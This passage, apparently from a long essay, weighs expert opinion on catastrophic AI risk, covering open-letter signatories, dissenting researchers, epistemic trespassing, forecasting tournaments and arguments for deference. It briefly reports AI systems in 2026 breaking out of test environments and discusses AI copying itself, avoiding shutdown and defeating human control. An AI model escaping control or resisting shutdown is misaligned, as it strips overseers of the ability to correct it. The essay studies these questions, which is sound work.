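These shares are very approximate. The signatories include a recruiter and an account executive, and some of those in the bottom row work for other parts of Google. The figures also come from the day of publication, when many employees may not have read the letter yet. Even so, a headline of "1,200 AI employees" gives a stronger impression of agreement than "about 4% of the staff at three companies".

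Not all of the 96% who had not signed were opposed. Some would have worried about their careers, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter. On the first day, 267 of 1,134 signatories withheld their names. So did six of the 13 current and former employees of AI companies who published a much more critical letter in 2024. The Hill quotes the group's complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. They asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk, so some employees' restrictions seem to have covered more than technical secrets.

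Statements also keep gaining signatures long after the new ones have stopped being evidence of expert opinion. The Superintelligence Statement had more than 700 signatories when AFP reported its launch, and the Future of Life Institute's website later showed 134,015. The later signatures are evidence of public support for a ban. The same experts also sign repeatedly. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2015 letter, the 2023 statement, the 2025 statement and the 2026 letter on containment, and helped write the September 2026 paper, so adding up the names on all five would count these two people ten times.

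A better method is to choose a group before looking at what its members think. One such group is the five founders of modern machine learning who won the 2018 and 2024 Turing Awards. Hinton, Bengio and Barto have endorsed the general claim, while LeCun and Sutton dissent. Five is a tiny sample, and the three 2018 winners have worked closely together for much of their careers, but nobody chose the five for their views on catastrophe. Their split also represents eminent opinion more fairly than a list containing only one side.

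### Do signatories copy each other?

Famous signatories attract more signatories. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* reported just over 70 signatories on 11 January 2015, and the total eventually passed 11,000. If later signatories signed simply because they trusted Stephen Hawking or Stuart Russell, their signatures added almost no evidence.

But an expert can also form an opinion alone and wait for others to sign before revealing it. The Center for AI Safety designed its 2023 statement with such people in mind. It explained that experts can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the growing number of worried experts common knowledge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing in July 2026.

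We can't tell from a list of names which of the two happened, but the surveys help a little. In 2016, seven years before the extinction statement, the median machine learning researcher in the AI Impacts survey already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. The respondents couldn't have been copying the statement's signatories, so some of the later endorsements probably came from people who had been worried for years.

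The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* reports that its staff verified signatories through email or personal contact. This rules out forged names, but it doesn't show how carefully people had thought before signing.

### Who gains from alarm?

When the heads of AI companies said in 2023 that their technology might cause extinction, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Such a warning could work as marketing because it makes the technology sound impressive to investors. That October, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would burden their open-source competitors.

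Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which did not fit Ng's theory. That reply works for him, and similar replies would work for Russell or Barto, who are professors. Bengio now runs LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, so he has some interest in people taking the danger seriously, but he launched it in 2025, two years after he raised the alarm.

Company leaders are harder to defend this way, although some expressed the fear before they had much to sell. Shane Legg gave Kruel his worried estimate when DeepMind was a small start-up, and Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. These dates count against the idea that these leaders invented the danger to advertise a product. They don't rule out other motives, because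 fear of AI in the wrong hands also helped OpenAI attract its first donors and researchers.

Critics ask why these leaders keep building the technology if they are sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their explanation, that no company can slow down alone without losing ground. Sincere and cynical leaders would both say this, so it is weak evidence either way. Pachocki and Clark gave slightly stronger evidence of sincerity by putting their names to specific proposals that would burden their employers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory reporting and independent evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally. They acknowledge that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

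It is reasonable to give executives' signatures less weight without ignoring them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general claim has a 20% probability of being true, and that an executive would sign an extinction warning 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The executive's signature would raise the probability to 23%. The signature of a retired professor who would sign 30% of the time if the claim were true and 10% if it were false would raise the probability from 20% to 43%. Removing every executive from the 2023 list would weaken the case for the general claim only a little, because Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Barto would still be on it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, has also warned of an existential threat from AI that copies and improves itself.

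Dissenters have interests too. LeCun was a leading scientist at Meta for over a decade, then left to start a company developing an alternative to language models. Ng invests in AI start-ups. Their arguments still deserve an answer, as do Hinton's.

### What the earlier silence meant

Karnofsky once guessed that AI researchers kept quiet about the Singularity Institute's claims because they had a strong rebuttal. We know more about what two eminent researchers, Hinton and Bengio, were thinking. Both believed that superhuman AI was a long way off. That was a reasonable answer to the claim that the risk deserved immediate work, but not to the claim that such AI would be dangerous. Hinton was already pessimistic about the danger.

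If their colleagues thought the same way, an observer in the early 2010s could have correctly inferred from experts' silence that most of them did not expect superhuman AI soon. The experts may have been wrong about the timing, since researchers in the AI Impacts surveys brought their own forecasts forward by almost two decades between 2016 and 2024.

The theory of a hidden rebuttal also predicted that, as the subject became famous, researchers who knew of a decisive flaw in the argument would point it out and undecided colleagues would accept it. LeCun and Ng have since published their objections many times. Hinton and Bengio have known LeCun for more than thirty years and have heard his case in full, but they still disagree with him.

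## How much should disagreement from adjacent fields count?

LeCun, Ng and Sutton became known for building AI systems. Other well-known critics of AI risk claims are economists, cognitive scientists and forecasters, who may know more than any AI researcher about one part of the argument and much less about the rest. The weight given to their dissent should depend on which part they reject and how well they know it.

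### Four parts of the argument

The usual argument for catastrophe makes four claims about some period, such as the rest of this century:

- **Arrival:** AI far more capable than people will exist.
- **Goals:** It will pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
- **Control:** It will be able to defeat human attempts to control it.
- **Response:** Governments and companies will fail to prevent this in time.

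The probability of a catastrophe of this kind is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier claims are true:

$$P(\text{arrival}) \times P(\text{goals} \mid \text{arrival}) \times P(\text{control} \mid \text{arrival, goals}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{all three})$$

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six steps, multiplied his probabilities for each, and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

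| Claim | Fields with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Machine learning, cognitive science, economics of innovation |
| Goals | Machine learning, philosophy, psychology |
| Control | Computer security, biology, military studies |
| Response | Political science, law, economics, history |

Machine learning helps with arrival and goals, and economics with arrival and response, but no field covers all four.

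Suppose an observer gives the four claims invented probabilities of 80%, 40%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 8%. If an economist persuades the observer to lower the probability of arrival from 80% to 40%, the total falls to 4%. If slower progress also gives governments more time, so that the chance of a failed response drops from 50% to 25%, the total is 2%. But to bring 8% down to 0.1% by disputing arrival alone, the economist would have to show that it is only 1% likely. An expert who is right about one part can therefore greatly lower the estimated risk, but will seldom make it negligible.

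### How can a novice choose between experts?

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone who cannot judge a subject can be justified in trusting one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can learn something from experts' arguments even without being able to tell whether the premises are true. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and gets no answer, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought so beforehand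 and slightly fewer did afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules. Such a small shift is hardly evidence about which side knew more.

Agreement from other experts counts only under a condition that Goldman states exactly. Suppose expert *X* believes a claim *H*, and expert *Y* then agrees. Learning of *Y*'s agreement should make a novice more confident only if

$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

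*Y* can fail this test without always agreeing with *X*. If *Y* sides with *X* 80% of the time whether or not *X* is right, *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence that *X* is right. A hundred economists who all take their view of AI's abilities from the same two papers would add very little evidence about AI's arrival, although they might well catch each other's mistakes in economics.

Credentials show that other members of a field consider someone competent in it, but nobody awards them for a question that spans machine learning, security and politics. An outsider can more easily check whether an expert has interests that might bias them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, because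 consulting more of its members won't reveal it. AI safety researchers attract funding partly by showing that the danger is serious, while AI developers attract it partly by showing that the danger is manageable.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person today can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on that day can. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction after it happened. But some forecasts of AI progress can be checked each year, and these bear on the arrival of advanced AI.

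### Who is trespassing?

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, which medical researchers tested and rejected. Ballantyne (2019) calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts like Pauling pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. He thinks ordinary researchers often do this without noticing, because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what caused the dinosaurs' extinction, a question that requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

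Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hybridized question too. Almost everyone who gives an overall probability is trespassing on something.

Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident, unless they know that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. He thinks people can seldom justify any of these defences. Skills do sometimes transfer. In one experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But children in Brazil who could work out prices while selling snacks in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Since a small change of setting can stop people from using a skill they have, expertise in neural networks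 may not carry over to international politics, which is a much bigger change.

An economist who concludes that AI is safe because it will have little effect on productivity relies on unstated assumptions about the goals and abilities of future systems. AI researchers make the opposite mistake when they treat a forecast about technology as a forecast about society. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would obviously do better. He knew more than almost anyone about teaching machines to recognise images, but how many radiologists a hospital needs also depends on their other duties, the law, and how many scans doctors order. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. We should treat his or Bengio's predictions that companies will race each other or that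 governments will act too late as the opinions of well-informed outsiders, and do the same with an economist's predictions about what neural networks will never do.

Ballantyne thinks people can still take on questions that involve other fields. They can learn the other field, answer a narrower question, work with someone who has the missing expertise, or state a conditional conclusion, such as "if the other field is right about this, then that follows". Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only for people who know when and to whom to defer, and who take other people's opinions very seriously.

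In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith objects to the metaphor of trespassing and asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. This is hard to answer for AI risk, because AI developers and AI safety researchers could each claim the subject and dismiss everyone else. If Karnofsky was right that no established field owned it, then "you are not an expert in this" applies to nearly everybody and doesn't help decide whose views should count. It is more useful to ask which of the four claims a person is qualified to discuss.

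### Which parts do the critics dispute?

**Daron Acemoglu**, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, mainly disputes the speed of change. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. Other researchers had estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the economy, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu multiplied that 4.6% by his estimate of the average cost savings on those tasks, about 14.4%, to get 0.66%.

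This is a conditional conclusion of the kind Ballantyne recommends. Acemoglu is an expert on how automation affects an economy, but he took his figures for what AI can do from other sources. If AI becomes able to do most intellectual work, including research, his method may still be valid, but those figures will not be. A small effect on productivity by 2034 is also little reassurance about the decades after it.

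His column *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024) also disputes the claim about goals. He thinks people who fear machines with their own agenda treat them too much like humans, and that what matters is who controls the technology and for what purpose. He has no special expertise on what neural networks learn to pursue, so this objection carries less weight than his economics. But he has studied institutions for most of his career, and his work on how they respond gives some support to people who worry about AI. *Power and Progress* (2023), written with Simon Johnson, describes a thousand years in which powerful groups often steered new technology to suit themselves. He and Todd Lensman have also published a model in which society should adopt a transformative technology slowly if misuse could lead to disaster.

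Melanie Mitchell disputes claims about both the arrival of general AI and the goals it would pursue. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that researchers repeatedly mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. In a 2019 article for *The New York Times*, she objected to the idea that a machine could be superhumanly intelligent and still pursue a foolish goal literally, with disastrous results for everyone. She wrote that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that nobody has shown it can be separated from them.

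The usual reply to Mitchell is that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, as con artists do. Mitchell could answer that con artists have human motives and don't try to turn the world into paperclips. Neither side has much evidence about machines. Cognitive scientists have studied evolved minds, and nobody knows how far their findings apply to trained ones.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, mainly disputes whether current methods will lead to general intelligence, though he is often listed with people who dismiss AI risk. He argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the dominant approach would not produce reliable general intelligence without methods based on explicit symbols and rules. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he has argued that unreliable AI can do great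 harm without being very intelligent. Progress since 2022 counts against a literal reading of his title but has less bearing on his complaint about reliability, which is as much a reason for worry as for calm.

The computer scientists **Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor** concentrate on control and response. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly. They doubt that anyone would let an AI system run something important before it had proved reliable at lesser tasks, and they would rather rely on many separate safeguards than on giving the system the right goals. People who fear catastrophe reply that a capable system with bad goals might behave well until it had the chance to do otherwise, so a good record proves less than it would for a lift or an aeroplane. AI companies can also use their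 own systems for research long before hospitals and banks adopt them, which is what worries Chan and colleagues.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI escaping human control within a few years. Both groups accepted that if AI able to do almost everything people can do arrived and spread soon, it would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such AI will arrive and spread soon.

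Narayanan and Kapoor separately object to the probability estimates themselves. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability from the frequency of similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from a record of good judgment on similar questions, and that none of these is available for human extinction by AI. If they are right, governments should not rely on an estimate of either 20% or 0.1%, so the objection doesn't show that the risk is small.

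All five reject the strong claim, but for different reasons, some of which conflict. Counting them as five votes against it would hide this. Someone who accepts Acemoglu's economics should lower the probability of early arrival but keep the same estimate for goals.

### Did AI safety researchers join because they were worried?

Critics from adjacent fields often say that AI safety specialists are no better able to judge the risk, because people go into AI safety when they already fear a catastrophe. The standard comparison is with philosophers of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 15% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Few atheist philosophers take this as strong evidence for God, since believers are more likely to choose the subject.

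Suppose that 10% of the people who could do AI safety research are already worried, and that worried people are ten times as likely to join the field as the rest. About 53% of newcomers would then be worried when they joined. Selection alone could produce a field in which 95% were worried if worried people were about 170 times as likely to join. That ratio isn't absurd, because unworried people have so little reason to apply. So the share of AI safety researchers who fear catastrophe is very weak evidence that their fear is justified.

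The comparison is imperfect, because many people believe in God from childhood, whereas few grow up fearing misaligned AI. Most AI safety researchers presumably became worried by reading the arguments, so their worry reflects some assessment of them. But a survey of the field leaves out people who read the same arguments, found them weak and chose other work.

Other specialists choose their fields for similar reasons. People become climate scientists because they care about the climate, and people who expect AI to be wonderful are more likely to build it. Climate scientists, however, can check their views against thermometer and satellite data. AI safety researchers study systems that mostly don't exist yet, so they have had less chance to correct their views through observation.

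Some researchers who know the arguments well are also fairly optimistic. In January 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised conversations that AI Impacts had with him and three others. All four found the traditional arguments for AI risk rather unconvincing and doubted that AI would improve in sudden jumps. They expected researchers to see problems coming and try to fix them.

Shah put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra effort by people who focus on the long-term future. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI improved in a sudden jump, though with much less confidence. Paul Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Adam Gleave gave about a 10% chance that making AI safe was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests.

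Shah, Christiano and Gleave all worked on AI safety at the time, so joining the field did not require a belief that doom was likely. Their statements support the general claim and count against the strong one. Christiano has since sounded more worried. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The second estimate is probably the source of the figure of about 50% in public lists.

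The fourth researcher was Robin Hanson, an economist who knows the arguments about AI risk as well as most specialists. Some people describe the danger as a principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different interests. Hanson said that in the economic literature, the losses from such problems tend to be limited even when the agent is cleverer than the principal. He was pointing to a body of work that others could check, which is the kind of contribution an adjacent field can make. Shah found the claim hard to believe and replied that he and others had looked for supporting papers and had not found many. A novice who can't assess the economics can still ask Hanson for the papers.

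### What happened when they talked to each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, has twice brought together worried experts and sceptical forecasters to see whether they would come to agree.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' reasoning. Prizes rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was meant to produce a consensus, but in most categories of risk it didn't.

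The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were more worried in general. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the median expert across all fields gave a 20% chance of some kind of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Selection may explain some of the difference between the groups, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

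The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism community suggested the worried experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

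| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| – after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

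Even the small shift in the worried group's estimate is weak evidence that debate changed minds, because many participants did not credit their updates to arguments they had heard. The Institute found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they disagreed. A reader of the full report noticed one exception. The worried group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and the sceptics left this out of their summary of it. The omission is important because estimates of the risk tend to be low when people multiply the probabilities of the steps towards catastrophe, and high when they multiply those of the steps towards survival.

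The Institute traced the disagreement to four questions that closely match the four parts of the argument: when AI will far surpass people in everything relevant, how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Two people can differ moderately about each of these hard questions and end up with totals that look absurd to each other. The final estimates of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 170, yet someone who gives each of the four parts a probability of 67% gets 20%, and someone who gives each of them 19% gets about 0.13%. The participants' actual disagreement was not divided so evenly among the four parts.

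Two different ways of thinking lay behind the four questions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of humans wiped out many less intelligent species. One commenter on the results suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to give a long argument, whereas sceptics only have to point out that it has never happened before. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. Both points have force. The worried group has a heavier burden of proof, but the length of its argument isn't evidence of bad faith.

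Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects in various fields, and found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. So the lack of convergence on AI is only weak evidence that either side was stubborn.

The sceptics were also less dismissive than their 0.12% estimate might suggest. Many of them thought their own estimates worryingly high, and a 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people means almost ten million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The 30% in the table includes large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, but it still means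 that many sceptics had more doubts about when AI might cause a catastrophe than about whether it could.

Participants also looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke out of their test environments, are closer to a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but a sceptic who agrees with LeCun that they were engineering errors may not change their mind much.

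### Whose forecasts have been better?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which makes Goldman's test of track records possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each group's probabilities with the outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
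| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid progress in language models. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. This is a reason to trust the experts more about AI's arrival, but it has little bearing on goals, control or response.

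Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not always underestimate change. The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so comparing forecasting records to date cannot settle the dispute about catastrophe.

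More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will hardly favour either group.

Even the sceptics of 2023 were as confident as the worried group that AI would beat people at most intellectual work by 2100, so they lend little support to dissent that assumes this will take centuries. Someone who agrees with them about this but still thinks the risk is tiny must either expect AI to take much longer to go far beyond people, or base that view on AI's goals, people's ability to control it, or how they would respond.

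### Would good evidence have produced agreement?

Sceptics sometimes argue that if the evidence for AI risk were good, experts would agree, as they do about climate change. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the American government that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by roughly 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Nine years later, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and by the mid-1990s it had concluded that humans were discernibly affecting the climate. Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm about AI in 2023, and their colleagues are still divided.

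Comparing expert opinion on AI risk with today's consensus on climate change leaves out the long period before climate scientists agreed. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and for decades most scientists doubted that it mattered. They came to agree after continuous measurements of carbon dioxide began in 1958, computer models improved, and temperatures rose. AI researchers have had decades to discuss the idea of an intelligence explosion but only a few years to study systems capable enough to test parts of it.

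Climate experts also agree much less once a question crosses into another field. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey of 19 experts on how much damage warming would do. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than those of mainstream economists. Both groups could accept the same temperature forecast and still disagree about what the warming would do to farms, cities and incomes. Almost every step in an argument about AI risk crosses fields in the same way.

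The sceptics' argument has some force. Evidence strong enough to make catastrophe nearly certain should have persuaded more of the people who have studied it, including Shah and Hanson. Their continued disagreement is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's estimate of almost 100%. But strong evidence that AI is safe should also have produced agreement, and Hinton, Bengio and many others remain unconvinced. Lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason for less confidence in either direction, so it weakens the strong claim, which requires a high probability of catastrophe, more than the general claim, which requires only a serious chance of it.

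## Should an observer defer to experts or judge the arguments?

Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and both know far more about neural networks than almost all of their readers. An observer can treat their opinions as evidence and settle somewhere between them, or study the arguments and side with whoever has the better ones.

### The case for deference

Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), favours deference about as strongly as anyone. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about a tree, but Adam is still 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about the tree has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam can't understand why the shape of the leaves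 doesn't persuade Beatrice, but she is just as puzzled by him, so his puzzlement gives him no reason to favour his own view.

Averaging the two figures still uses what Adam knows about the leaves, though he may feel that it throws this away, because his 80% already takes them into account. If he then raised the average because of the leaves, he would count them twice.

Larger groups do even better. If 100 people independently guess the number of sweets in a jar, and are as likely to guess too high as too low, their average will typically be off by about a tenth as much as one person's guess. An observer should move most of the way towards the views of people who know more.

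The observer's aim is to estimate what Lewis calls an idealised consensus of experts. This means giving more weight to better-informed people, correcting for known biases and discounting copied opinions, rather than just counting heads. If the experts are badly divided, the observer should have little confidence in any answer.

People often justify not deferring to experts by pointing out the experts' faults. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so may amateurs, who also know less economics. Someone who dismisses AI researchers because of their salaries, or AI safety researchers because they were worried about AI before they joined the field, may be right about the bias and still be a worse judge than the people they dismiss.

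In *Common Sense as a Prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead defended a milder kind of deference, in which an observer should reason as a wide range of trustworthy people would if they had the observer's evidence and cared about getting the answer right. He called these people's standards "elite common sense" and suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League type of education as a rough guide to whose standards to use. An observer may therefore disagree with these people's current views, provided that the observer's evidence would change their minds.

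The way to test an argument about AI risk is to try to persuade some experts of it. Winning a debate isn't enough. A brilliant creationist could out-argue an ordinary schoolchild who believes in evolution, but the child should hardly change their mind, because they know that other people could out-argue the creationist.

Beckstead, who credited many of his ideas to Karnofsky, applied them to Less Wrong and effective altruism, the two communities where much of the early worry about AI was concentrated. He suspected that well-informed outsiders would take these communities more seriously than outsiders did at the time, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of the communities' more unusual views. AI risk was among the best known of those views in 2013. His advice implied that people should investigate AI risk but not be confident of catastrophe.

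### What would experts think if they looked?

Deferring to experts is harder when few have studied the question. Lewis once estimated how much ill health a doctor prevents in a career, and thought he might be the world's leading expert because almost nobody else had tried. He suggests comparing such an estimate with what experts believe about related questions, and asking whether many reasonable people would agree with it if they examined the case. He became less confident in his figure because he expected many such people to distrust his methods.

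People who imagine how an expert would respond to an argument tend to imagine the expert agreeing with them, so it is better to ask a real one. Lewis relays a suggestion that a believer and a sceptic bet on whether a particular expert would change their mind after reading the believer's case, with the loser paying the expert's fee. Karnofsky would have lost such a bet on *Superintelligence*, which AI researchers received better than he had expected.

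An observer may also need to understand a question to know which experts to ask. In the early 1940s, someone might have wondered whether a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than any yet built. Lewis supposes that specialists in explosives would mostly have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

For AI risk, the median AI researcher's estimate in 2024 was 10%, and the median superforecaster's in 2022 was 0.38%. Their average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 2%. The two groups answered different questions, so neither average is a true consensus. But the averages show that someone who wants to defer still has to decide whom to include and how to combine their answers.

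Lewis admits that simple averaging sometimes fails. Suppose two people each see a different coin land heads, and each reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Either would have reported 0% after seeing tails, so they can be certain that both coins are heads. Experts who know different facts can likewise have good reason to end up more or less worried than any of them was alone.

Lewis considers a compromise in which observers work out for themselves how the parts of an argument fit together, but take the probability of each part from the people who know it best. For example, some astronomers once declared space travel impossible. They agreed with rocketry pioneers about how much acceleration it required, but they were not experts on whether a rocket could produce it.

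This approach suits the four-part argument about AI risk because an observer can ask different specialists about different parts. But nobody has studied the goals of a system far more capable than people, so the observer has no established expert judgment to defer to on that part.

### When evidence replaces the expert

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains when an observer can ignore who made an argument. In his example, a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night. The path has a 90% chance of being slippery when the sprinkler is running and is dry when it is off. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90% whether or not they know it is night, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

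Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works the same way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts believe it because of that evidence. An observer who has all the same evidence and understands it learns nothing more from the experts' belief.

In an example with invented numbers, a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. A test comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An expert with no other evidence reads the result correctly 90% of the time, then says "yes" if it looks positive and "no" if it looks negative.

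| What the observer knows | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| The expert says "no" | 26% |
| The result is definitely positive | 80% |
| – and the expert says "no" | 80% |
| The result looks positive to an observer who misreads 30% of results | 62% |
| – and the expert says "no" | 32% |

An observer who is certain the result is positive knows the expert has misread it, so the expert's opinion makes no difference. But if the observer often misreads results, there is a 79% chance that the observer made the mistake, and the expert's opinion cuts the probability of the claim roughly in half.

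Most people who read about AI risk are closer to the unreliable observer. *Argument Screens Off Authority* accepts that arguments can replace authority only for someone able to follow them. Experts are also more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and some of their judgments depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson added that people seldom publish a full technical case, and that the arguments they publish are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky himself warned that laypeople would do even worse at checking the evidence on global warming than at choosing an authority.

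An argument can also look complete because nobody has published the objections yet, so a reader can understand everything in print and still be overconfident. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel says it would have been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap. People who expected a leap had not addressed many of the possible arguments for gradual progress, and when others later published such arguments, a number of readers found them persuasive.

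Laypeople can judge some steps in an argument themselves. For example, they can see without a computer science degree that Etzioni's poll asked AAAI Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

### When could a whole field be wrong?

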